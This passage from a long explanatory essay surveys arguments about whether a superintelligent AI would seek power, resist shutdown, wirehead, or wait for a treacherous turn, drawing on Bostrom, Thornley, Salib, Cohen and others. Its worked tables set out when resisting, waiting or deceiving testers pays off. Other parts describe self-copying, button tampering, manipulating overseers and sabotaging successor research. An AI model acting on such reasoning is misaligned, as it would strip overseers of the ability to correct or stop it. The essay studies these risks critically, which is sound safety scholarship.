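Gallow's result about resources is less reassuring than it sounds, because if money or computer chips give an agent more choices later, the bias toward having more choices also favours acquiring them. According to Thorstad, Gallow answers one version of this worry by saying that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. That could matter to an agent that wants to trade or debate, but not much to one that wants to compute digits of pi. Gallow's better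 answer is that an agent can tend to keep some options open without tending to keep as many open as possible.

Clark replies that the incentive to survive doesn't depend on a statistical bias in its favour. If a goal takes a month of work, an agent turned off after a week achieves less of it, whatever the goal is. This reply is strong for the AI that companies want to build, since they mostly want it to finish work. It covers fewer cases than Bostrom's thesis, because it doesn't apply to an agent whose goal needs no further work, or to one that expects a successor to finish the job. Clark also concedes that showing the direction of the effect without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

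### How much power a goal calls for

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Whether that is true depends on what it means to promote a goal. Some philosophers have proposed that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, and others that it does so if it fits the goal in a suitable way. Sharadin argues that both accounts undermine Bostrom's conclusion.

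The difficulty with the first account is easiest to see with a limited goal. Suppose a machine's only goal is to find the millionth digit of pi. Taking over a galaxy would make success more likely than doing nothing would. But an ordinary computer can find that digit in about a second, so taking over a galaxy would make success barely more likely than running the program would. Whether an action makes success "more likely" therefore depends on what we compare it with.

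This is a fair objection to a general claim about what nearly all agents have reason to do. It is less reassuring about an agent that maximises expected utility, which can choose between its options without a theory of promotion. If it wants as many digits as possible, taking over the galaxy has a much higher expected utility.

Even the limited goal may not be safe. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake after the first check, and each further check cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was. The second check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the third by 0.09 and the fourth by 0.009. The gains never reach zero, so an agent with nothing else to do would go on checking forever if it saw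 no downside to checking. If it considered each check as bad as a drop of 0.1 percentage points in its chance of success, it would stop after the second.

In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but that it may not help us predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, controlling a government ministry would be more useful than controlling a chip factory to a machine that wants to change the law, but the pi machine would have more use for the factory.

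This problem shrinks as the amount of power grows, because an agent that controlled everything would control both the ministry and the factory. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes the thesis a poor guide to an AI with modest opportunities but a better one to a superintelligence. Tarsney's point also partly answers Thorstad's objection that the thesis doesn't specify how much power an agent would seek, at least for agents whose goals don't give them reason not to take control.

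### Foresight and cost

These objections still leave a tendency to seek survival and power, and its strength depends on the agent's goals, how far ahead it plans and what it would have to give up to gain power.

Planning matters because options are only useful later. Suppose shutdown is worth 0.6 to an agent at every step, starting now, while staying on is worth nothing for one step and 0.8 at every step after that. The table shows the total value of each choice for a patient agent and an impatient one.

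| Discount rate γ | Value of shutdown | Value of staying on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 7.2 | stay on |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | shut down |

If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next step, and Turner and colleagues note that keeping options open then gives no advantage. But impatience doesn't always prevent expansion. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future at a steady rate and is deciding whether to keep sending out space probes. The resources a probe would bring back in 100 million years are worth almost nothing to the agent today, but the resources needed to launch it then matter just as little. If a launch is worthwhile now, every later one may be too.

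The theorem ignores the cost of staying on when people are trying to turn the agent off. It might have to give up resources, take risks or do something it dislikes. In the example with four end states, suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and resisting shutdown costs the agent *c*. It resists only if its best alternative beats shutdown by more than *c*. If staying on keeps *n* end states open, the proportion of agents that resist is

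*n*/(*n* + 1) − *c* + *c*^(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

| Cost of resisting | Resist with 3 end states open | Resist with 999 end states open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A moderate penalty changes the result greatly, even when staying on keeps hundreds of options open. The numbers depend on the artificial assumption that no outcome is worth more than 1. The pi machine has no such maximum, so a penalty that would stop most of the agents in the table might not stop it.

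An agent's own values can give it a reason not to seek power. Thorstad's scruples give him a reason not to rob a bank even if he would never be caught, because the robbery would go against something he cares about. An agent in the table that valued leaving people in control at 1 or more would never resist, however many options it gave up.

People can also deter an agent from resisting, though probably less so as it becomes more capable. If they would quickly catch and retrain a system that resisted, resisting would not be worth the risk. A system that could copy itself to another computer without anyone noticing would risk very little, so only its own goals could hold it back.

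## Arguments that a superintelligence would do nothing

The argument that an AI would seek power assumes that it is trying to achieve something in the world. Some critics think a superintelligence would have no such goal, because nobody would give it one or because it would only answer questions. Others think it would start with a goal but then lose interest in it, achieve it, or find a reason to hold back.

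### Whether a machine needs a drive to survive

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have both because natural selection is competitive, but an engineer who wants a machine to solve problems has no reason to add a wish to dominate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same argument in *Scientific American* in 2019. LeCun has used the example of orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals but live mostly alone, so natural selection did little to favor a desire to dominate a group.

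Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree with Pinker that an AI needn't have human instincts, and Pinker's premise that being clever is different from wanting something is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They disagree with him about whether a machine needs an instinct to resist being turned off. Stuart Russell thinks it doesn't, because "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead," a line that Human Progress's *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* quotes.

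Russell gave a fuller version in an online debate with LeCun and Zador in 2019. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. Somebody nearby might switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables that person. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot succeeds 99% of the time without pressing the button and 100% of the time if it presses it. The best plan is therefore to press the button, even though the robot has no fear of death or wish for power.

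LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would build such a robot without a safeguard in its objective. In Russell's example, a penalty for pressing the button would be enough if it were larger than 1% of the coffee's value. LeCun is right about the example, but an engineer can set that penalty only because she knows about the button. A superintelligence might find thousands of other ways to make itself harder to switch off, and the penalty would have to cover those too. They now disagree about how hard it is to design a good objective, and the absence of human drives doesn't settle that.

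An article in the online magazine Persuasion rejects the idea that AI will spontaneously "grow" its own goals and come to see humanity as a nuisance. People gave Russell's robot its goal, and it disables the person only because he might interrupt its work, so it neither grows its own goals nor sees humanity as a nuisance.

The dispute is partly about words. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether Stockfish "wants" to win at chess is "between you and your dictionary", because it will play the winning moves either way. The Hinternet, an online magazine, objects that the answer affects what we should predict, and that much of their argument makes sense only if AI really comes to want things.

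Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Stockfish defends its king as stubbornly as if it cared. But it does nothing to stop its owner closing the program mid-game, whereas a person who badly wanted to win would object. Like Müller and Cannon's ordinary Go program, Stockfish evaluates only moves on the board. The Hinternet is therefore right that winning at chess doesn't show that a system will pursue victory by other means. However, consciousness isn't needed to explain why Stockfish and the person differ. A program that searched through plans for the real world, and scored them by whether it won, could find a way to prevent its owner from closing it without having any feelings.

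The argument from missing drives fits systems like Stockfish, whose calculations never include the people who run them, and language models that produce one answer and stop. It fits badly once somebody gives a system a long task and enough information about the world to identify what could interrupt it.

### AI that only gives advice

People could try to keep a superintelligence in the first group by never letting it act. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky criticised Yudkowsky's institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for neglecting this option. He compared two kinds of program that both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An "agent" then carries out that action, while a "tool" explains it to the user.

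Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. If the driver doesn't like it, she can ask for another. The program isn't designed to get her to drive anywhere, so tricking her would serve no purpose. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run this way and that advanced AI probably would too.

Karnofsky also put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built a superintelligent agent with a carefully designed goal, even after 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof that the goal was safe. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way. With a tool instead of an agent, people could inspect each plan before they acted on it.

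Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a superhuman planner can't check every possible plan. Researchers took about 30 years to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves, and they had to invent new mathematics and software to do it. He argued that a tool able to do better would have to do original research, so it would be much less transparent than a route planner.

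People may also be unable to check the plan. A chess computer's full explanation for a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence to make a cancer drug, its users may have to trust its prediction of how the protein folds.

Yudkowsky thinks the danger returns if the tool is made to choose explanations that people understand, because it then has to predict how each possible explanation will affect the user and pick the one with the best effect. In an example he takes from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool only displays text, but it chooses the text for its effect on what the patient does. It reports that he will certainly die of the disease soon, and he takes his own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

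Karnofsky could reply that his tool scores plans and a separate routine displays the one with the highest score, so the tool doesn't choose its reports in that way. This reply works when a fixed display is enough, as it is for a map. When plans are too complicated to display simply, the tool's safety depends on how developers train it to explain them. If they reward explanations that users like or act on, they are training it to influence people.

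*Tools want to become agents* points out the further difficulty that a tool looking for the best way to use its owner's resources has to count itself as one of them. If a shop owner asks how to double her sales, the tool might correctly answer that she should let it run the shop. She can refuse, but a competitor who gets the same advice might follow it.

### Why people build agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs are at an economic disadvantage because slow humans have to carry out their advice. Under Amdahl's law, waiting for human approval limits how much a faster program can speed up share trading, so a firm that removes the human can overtake one that doesn't.

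Human checking can also lose its value. When people first played chess with computers as partners, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer suggested several moves and the human picked one. Branwen writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game.

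His other argument is that agents learn better because they can choose their own data, experiments and calculations instead of working with what they are given. Suppose a researcher wants to find a material's melting point to within a thousandth of the possible range. She needs roughly a thousand measurements if the temperatures are random, but only ten if she can choose each temperature after seeing the last result, because each measurement then halves the remaining range.

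This shows that choosing is valuable, but a tool could recommend the next temperature and wait for approval. Karnofsky suggested this for data collection, with people gradually dropping the approval step where it had proved unnecessary. The researcher would still need only ten measurements, so she would lose only time. The argument about learning therefore depends largely on the economic one, at least where there are few enough choices for a person to approve. Nobody could approve the millions of small choices an AI makes inside a single calculation, though few of those affect the outside world.

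Branwen adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose to only give advice. This is true of the best possible agent, but a real one also has to learn when not to act. A buyer may reasonably prefer a slightly weaker system that can't withdraw money from her bank account.

Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories about how to give an agent safe goals, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That may be good policy advice, but it implies that AI systems won't remain tools unless people are prevented from building agents.

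Branwen's economic prediction has held up well. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. They also think that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. Karnofsky's argument still applies to AlphaFold and other systems that answer narrow questions in a form people can test. It would apply to a superintelligence only if people agreed to limit it to answering such questions and gave up the speed they could gain by letting it act.

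### Wireheading

Even an agent might end up doing nothing if it found an easier way to get a high score. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let them stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, which some did thousands of times. In the AI equivalent, which researchers call wireheading, an agent changes its own goal or reward signal so that it scores highly without doing the task.

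Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that every superintelligence that people design will do this sooner or later. His example is a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three grid. The AI has to put the tiles in order. Its utility function gives

- 100 − *n* if the tiles are in order, and
- −*n* if they are not,

where *n* is the number of steps it has taken. From the starting position in his example, the AI can solve the puzzle in two moves, which scores 98.

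If the AI can also rewrite its utility function, it could replace the formula with one that gives infinity for every arrangement of the tiles. No solution to the puzzle can score higher, so Menezes concludes that the AI will rewrite the function, leave the tiles where they are and become inert. He says designers can't prevent this by protecting the function, because a superintelligence could defeat any protection that people can devise.

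The conclusion depends on which function the AI uses when it compares its options.

| What the AI does | Score by the original function | Score by the function it has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Solves the puzzle in two moves | 98 | 98 |
| Rewrites the function in one step | −1 | infinity |

Menezes uses the right-hand column, but until the AI rewrites its function, it can only judge its options by the original one. By that function, rewriting is worse than doing nothing, because it wastes a step and leaves the puzzle unsolved. The AI would refuse for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. Even if it knew that the new function would give it an infinite score, it would have no reason to want one.

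An AI that cares about the arrangement of the tiles will therefore solve the puzzle. Menezes's argument applies only to an AI that cares about the number its scoring system produces, which will try to change that number. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard recommends building the first kind, with a utility function that applies to its model of the world, so that fooling its own sensors wouldn't help. He compares this to a person who decides against wireheading because of what she cares about now, such as her health and the people close to her. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, also describes designs that remove an agent's reason to tamper with its reward.

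Developers may not be able to choose exactly what an AI values. They train it with rewards, and it may learn to value the reward, the result it was rewarded for, or something else that accompanied both in training. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) gives one reason to expect few systems to openly pursue the reward. If a system starts tampering with its reward early in training, its developers will notice that it isn't doing the task and discard it. He adds that a system might survive if it hid the tampering.

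### A wirehead that defends itself

An AI that did value its reward signal might still be very active. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies idealised agents that have a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. One of these agents tries to collect as much reward as possible, up to 1 at each step, and it programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever.

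It doesn't even have to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box and *r* the average reward it expects without using it, if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), since the reward can't exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*),

if not sooner. An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 needs to be 67% sure, and one that already expects 0.9 needs to be 91% sure.

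Two of the other agents also use the box. One reaches its goal by making the right observations, so it fakes them if that is quicker. The other is rewarded for correct predictions, so it feeds itself observations that are easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it made up.

Ring and Orseau first assume that these agents can't be harmed, then let the environment alter an agent's code. The reward-seeking agent already gets the highest possible reward at every step, so it can get more only by lasting longer. Suppose that reward is 1 and the agent plans over 1,000 steps. It collects 1,000 if it stays intact, but only 400 if somebody replaces its program after 400 steps, because it gets nothing after that. Ring and Orseau prove for a simplified case that this agent's best strategy is the same as that of an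 agent whose only goal is survival. The goal-seeking agent is harder to predict because it can't watch for danger while feeding itself false observations. It might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or removing whatever threatens it.

Menezes's AI stops for good because its new function assigns infinite value to every arrangement of the tiles. If the function also assigns infinite value to a future in which somebody switches the AI off, the AI has no reason to object. An AI that receives its reward one step at a time does have a reason, because each extra step adds to its total. Whether a wirehead is harmless therefore depends on what it rewrites and whether it can still lose anything it values.

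Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a similar conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Suppose people rate how well things are going, a screen displays the rating, and an AI receives as its reward whatever number a camera pointed at the screen records. From past experience, the AI can't tell whether its reward depends on the state of the world or on what the camera records. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera, which would bring a large gain if the reward depends on what the camera records and no gain otherwise. A capable agent therefore has good reason to try this, and if it does, it gets the high reward.

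The agent would then have reason to keep anyone from ever removing the paper, and more guards, spare cameras and energy would each make its removal slightly less likely. Cohen and Hutter conclude in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, that humanity would probably not survive a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. Hutter had invented AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky that Hutter came to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

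These results assume an agent that plans far ahead and actually pursues reward. They don't show that trained systems will be like that, and Salib's point about discarded systems is some reason to doubt it. But they make Menezes's argument much less reassuring, because the systems most likely to tamper with their reward also have a reason to stop people from restoring it.

Menezes thinks a designed AI would still be dangerous from about human level until it is clever enough to defeat the protection around its utility function. He concludes that better protection would make the AI more dangerous, because it would prolong that period. The AI might also start an evolutionary process before it became inert.

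Menezes makes an exception for systems that evolve. If many AIs copy themselves with small changes and compete for resources, the ones that have an infinite score and do nothing will leave few copies. Those that try to persist will take their place, and he thinks nobody could control a superintelligence produced this way. He says ordinary neural network training isn't evolution in this sense, because it doesn't favour systems that persist. Still, a company that found its new model inert would change the training until it had a model that kept working. This selects for usefulness, which is much better than selecting for survival at any cost, but it would remove inert systems just as reliably.

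### Goals that can be finished

An AI might also do what people asked and then stop. LeCun argued to Russell in 2019 that once a robot has delivered the coffee it was asked to fetch, it no longer has any reason to avoid being switched off.

Bostrom's example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips is a reply to this argument, since the agent might never stop checking them. In Salib's household example, an AI that has to remove the dust from one room without damaging the furniture uses a large share of the world's resources to look for specks it has missed.

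The trouble comes from combining a limited goal with a method that always prefers a higher chance of success. Suppose the cleaning AI has four plans:

| Plan | Chance that the room is clean |
|---|---|
| Vacuum once | 96% |
| Vacuum, then inspect | 99% |
| Fill the house with sensors | 99.9% |
| Turn the town's factories over to making sensors | 99.99% |

An agent that maximises the chance picks the last plan unless its goal also takes the plan's downsides into account. A "satisficer", which accepts any plan that meets a set standard, would accept the first plan if the standard were 95%. But all four plans meet that standard, so the rule also allows it to choose the factories, and its choice depends on which plan it thinks of first. *Tools want to become agents* quotes the slogan "satisficers want to become maximisers". One way to meet the standard is to build a maximiser and let it do the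 job.

Engineers can reduce the danger by making the AI first consider plans that use few resources, penalizing it for the resources it uses, and setting a deadline. If the goal is only for the room to be clean at noon, gaining power in the afternoon doesn't help. These measures suit small tasks with an obvious end better than they suit many commercial tasks, because a company that wants an AI to keep a website running or increase profits doesn't want it to finish.

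### Reluctance to build a successor

An AI could also have strong ambitions and still decide against making itself more intelligent. Salib argues that a capable AI would have the same reason to fear a superintelligence that people have, since the stronger system might not share its goals. In his example, a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI begins to dismantle the computer the old one runs on.

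Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If the goal is "maximise the paperclips that I make", a successor with that goal would maximise its own paperclips and compete with the first AI. Even if both systems are trained on the same reward, they may learn different goals. The first AI might have learned to value bending metal into paperclips. Its successor might find that casting them in moulds is faster, and learn to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but from the first AI's point of view it would be wasting metal that could have been bent.

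Salib thinks three abilities matter: seeing this risk, improving AI, and making sure that a successor shares one's goals. He expects AI to gain them in that order, because most people can follow the argument about risk, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has worked out how to make an AI share their goals. An AI at about human level would therefore understand the danger before it could remove it. Salib predicts that progress would stall at that level for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

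In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. They have in mind AIs that can understand and edit themselves freely. Salib agrees that an AI would improve itself once it could reliably pass on its goals, so they disagree mainly about what happens before then.

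Some improvements also carry little risk. An AI that runs the same program on faster chips will probably keep its goals. Salib replies that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and that a mind running at enormous speed might develop new priorities. The first objection is weak if the company that owns the AI is already buying the chips.

An AI's reluctance to build a successor also depends on what would happen if it did nothing. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of achieving its goal by itself, while a successor would have a 90% chance if it shared the goal and no chance if it didn't. Building the successor then makes sense only if the AI is at least 89% sure that the goal will carry over (0.8 divided by 0.9). But if people are about to replace the AI, its own chance might be only 20%, and being 22% sure would be enough. Salib himself expects people to stop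 running old models when they have better ones.

AI may not get to decide whether to work on its successors. *Shouldn’t taking over the world be easier than recursively…*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that developers will make it do so. Anthropic already uses Claude for much of its own AI research, and METR found that the pace there had doubled, which is hard to reconcile with effective resistance by Claude. So we can't rely on AI's reluctance to slow progress at present. This doesn't refute Salib, who accepts that people could use more limited AI to improve AI. His argument is about systems that have firm goals of their own and understand what a successor might do to them.

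An AI that fears its successor would not be passive either. Salib suggests that such AIs might work together to stop people from building stronger ones, by corrupting data, adding bugs to code, damaging hardware and producing false results that mislead researchers. He thinks this could save humanity from superintelligence, but it would also mean that AIs were already deceiving and overruling their owners. The argument therefore applies to an ambitious AI at about human level that can't yet control what it builds. It gives a reason to expect a slower intelligence explosion, but not to expect AIs to be obedient.

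### Caution about being in a simulation

In his 2014 book, Bostrom described a restraint that might work even on an AI that could easily defeat everyone. The AI might think it was in a computer simulation, with somebody watching how it behaved. If it expected the watchers to reward cooperation or punish an attempt to seize power, it might cooperate. Nobody would have to build the simulation, as long as the AI considered it likely. Developers already test AI in artificial settings, so the suspicion would have some basis.

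How well this works depends on how much more the AI would gain by seizing power than by cooperating. Suppose that cooperating is worth 1 to it, whether or not its world is real. Seizing power is worth 1,000 if the world is real and nothing if it is a simulation, because the watchers would shut the AI down. The AI then cooperates only if it thinks the chance of a simulation is above 99.9%. If seizing power is worth only 1.1, because cooperation already gives the AI nearly everything it wants, a chance of just over 9% is enough.

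The calculation also assumes that the AI cares about what happens inside a simulation. A paperclip maximiser might count only real paperclips. Nothing it did in a simulation would then matter to its goal, unless whoever runs the simulation would reward it by making real paperclips. Without that prospect, it would do best to seize power as if its world were real, even if it thought the world was almost certainly simulated.

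This kind of caution therefore fits an AI that has modest wants and values what it gets inside a simulation as well as outside. Even then, the caution would last only while the AI doubted whether its world was real. People would have to avoid giving it convincing evidence that it was, which might be difficult if they also wanted the AI to do useful scientific work.

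## What a superintelligence would do about limits set by people

Suppose a superintelligence has goals that keep it active, and knows that people can restrict its access, retrain it or switch it off. It could comply with those limits, wait for a better chance to escape them, resist at once, or bargain for more freedom. If it cares only about its goals, it will choose the response it expects to serve them best.

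### Complying, waiting and resisting

Suppose that complying is worth 40 to the system and breaking free is worth 100. A failed attempt to break free is worth 0, because people would then shut the system down or retrain it. If an attempt now has a 20% chance of success, its expected value is 20, so complying is better.

The system could also behave well for now and try later, when its chance of success has risen to 80%. But people may retrain it before then, and a system with new goals wouldn't carry out the old plan. If it has a 90% chance of keeping its goals until then, the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72.

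| Case | Comply | Resist now | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of keeping its goals | 40 | 20 | 72 | wait |
| 40% chance of keeping its goals | 40 | 20 | 32 | comply |
| 90% chance, but complying is worth 95 | 95 | 20 | 72 | comply |

If complying is worth 95, the system complies in every case. Breaking free could add only 5, so an attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 95%.

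The example assumes that the system knows its chances, gets only one attempt, and sees nothing wrong with deceiving people. It also assumes that waiting brings no reward before the attempt. But a waiting system looks the same as a compliant one, so people would give it the same rewards in the meantime. If those rewards came to 10, waiting would be worth 42 in the second row, more than complying.

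Another assumption is that retraining doesn't affect the value of complying. But if retraining changed the system's goals, the system might then achieve very little toward its present ones. Suppose people retrain it so often that it has only a 10% chance of keeping its goals, which lowers the value of complying to 10. Waiting is then worth 8, and resisting at once becomes the best choice because it is worth 20. Frequent retraining could therefore provoke an early attempt to resist. People should still prefer an early attempt to a later one, because the early one fails four times out of five.

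### The treacherous turn

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the AI's strategy is to wait. In an extract from his 2014 book, published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes how this could fool people. Over the years, driverless cars crash less often and military robots cause less collateral damage as their software gets smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in an isolated environment, find that its behaviour also improves as it becomes more intelligent, and release it.

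The trend misleads them because it comes from systems that had nothing to gain by misbehaving. If the system in the table expected no better chance later, it would comply until its chance of success passed 40%. A tester who gradually raised that chance from 1% to 39% would see it comply every time, and she could not tell from her results that it would stop complying at 41%.

*Treacherous Turn*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, describes how an AI that becomes more capable can take by force what it used to get through trade, and can stop its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals. A weak AI may prefer trade because trade is the best it can do, so its early cooperation isn't necessarily deceptive.

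In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI doesn't plot against anyone until late in its development. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it gives helpful answers and earns money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If people could still stop it, it hides the idea until they can't. An inspector who read the AI's every thought in the early years would have found only a wish to please the sponsor.

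Gradual progress gives people some protection. If developers build many systems, each slightly more capable than the last, one of them may well overestimate its chances and try to escape its limits too early, which would warn everyone. The warning would help much less if developers responded by training the next system until the visible misbehaviour stopped, because a system that had learned to hide its plans would pass the same tests as one that had no such plans.

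### Whether one system could overpower everyone else

A treacherous turn is most dangerous if the AI has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. He thought being first might be enough for a superintelligence to gain one.

A head start matters more the faster AI is improving. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the amount of work AI can do doubles every year, the leader's AI can do about 1.4 times as much as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI can do 64 times as much. A decisive advantage is therefore much more likely in an intelligence explosion than at the pace researchers have measured so far.

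Even a large lead may not be enough for an AI to take control. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and it didn't take over the world. This was partly because its leaders didn't want to, and an AI might lack that restraint.

Critics object that a rebellious AI would face other AIs as well as people. Rivals with different goals would have reason to stop it, since its victory would prevent them from carrying out their own plans. If they cut its later chance of success from 80% to 40%, the value of waiting falls from 72 to 36 in the first row of the table, and complying becomes the best option. But a rival that got very little from complying might join the rebellion in return for a share of the gains, particularly if the AIs could make reliable agreements with one another and people couldn't.

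Human institutions are also powerful. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A month later, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from.

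Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. He also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. That figure is approximate because two language models classified the incidents, and stopping the system may not have been possible in many of them. Governments clearly have the power to close a data centre, but it is much less clear whether they would know in time that they needed to, or who would give the order.

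A system may not need to overpower anyone. Clark argues that an agent with a settled goal has a reason to make people less likely to override it, and that it would use whichever method is easiest. It could remove the people, make itself indispensable, influence them, or simply comply if that is easiest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how people could permanently lose control without any sudden disaster by handing over too many decisions.

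Clark thinks that even an agent that correctly values human welfare might manipulate the few people who can switch it off. If it cares equally about eight billion people and ten of them control the switch, completely ruining those ten lives would reduce total welfare by one part in 800 million. By the agent's values, any larger gain for everyone else would justify the manipulation.

This depends on the harm falling only on those ten. If losing control of the machine would leave people everywhere worse off, the harm would be far greater. Clark also assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason to let them correct it.

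### Thornley's shutdown theorem

In a 2015 paper, Yudkowsky, Soares and two colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" for an AI that tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off. They also wanted such an AI to avoid deceiving its programmers, repair its safety measures if they broke, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changed.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is easy for a program such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, which doesn't know that people could turn it off, but harder for an agent that knows about the button and can interfere with it.

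Suppose there is a 30% chance that people will press the button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent could tamper with the button to cut that to 5%, or provoke people into pressing it and raise the chance to 90%. Thornley proves what it will do if it meets six conditions:

- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it predicts will follow.
- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
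- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the better one.
- If it likes two prospects equally, it doesn't mind how probability is divided between them.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

An agent that meets these conditions and prefers staying on will reliably try to prevent people from pressing the button. Tampering moves 25 percentage points of probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more, and the agent has no preference against tampering itself. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers being shut down will try to get people to press the button. The theorem doesn't require the agent to have a utility function, so it covers more agents than the usual argument that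 a machine would value survival as a means to its goals.

The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows that it is hard to make such an agent useful. The second theorem adds an assumption called Completeness, which says that given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or likes them exactly equally. His example is an agent that discovers facts. It can find from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and for runs of the same length it prefers more facts to fewer.

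If the agent likes a short run with three facts as much as a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to a short run with three. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can be neutral about at most six, so in at least 30 it cares whether it stays on.

Tampering would usually take time and effort, which the first theorem ignores. Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent may tamper anyway. Suppose the agent would rather find no facts in the first period and 101 in the second than 50 in the first and none in the second. It would then give up the 50 facts if it could use the effort to prevent a shutdown before the second period. A less patient agent would give up less, but it would also be less useful, since most worthwhile work brings its benefits later.

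The obvious solution is to train the agent to dislike tampering, which violates the last of the six conditions. Thornley doubts that developers could rely on this. An agent punished for blocking access to the button might learn only not to block access. It could still hide its behaviour, build a decoy button, make threats or copy itself somewhere that has no button. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when it has an unusually good opportunity. Better methods of checking the results of training would make both problems less serious.

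### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts Thornley's proof but denies that it shows it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. People worried about extinction need to show that this is hard.

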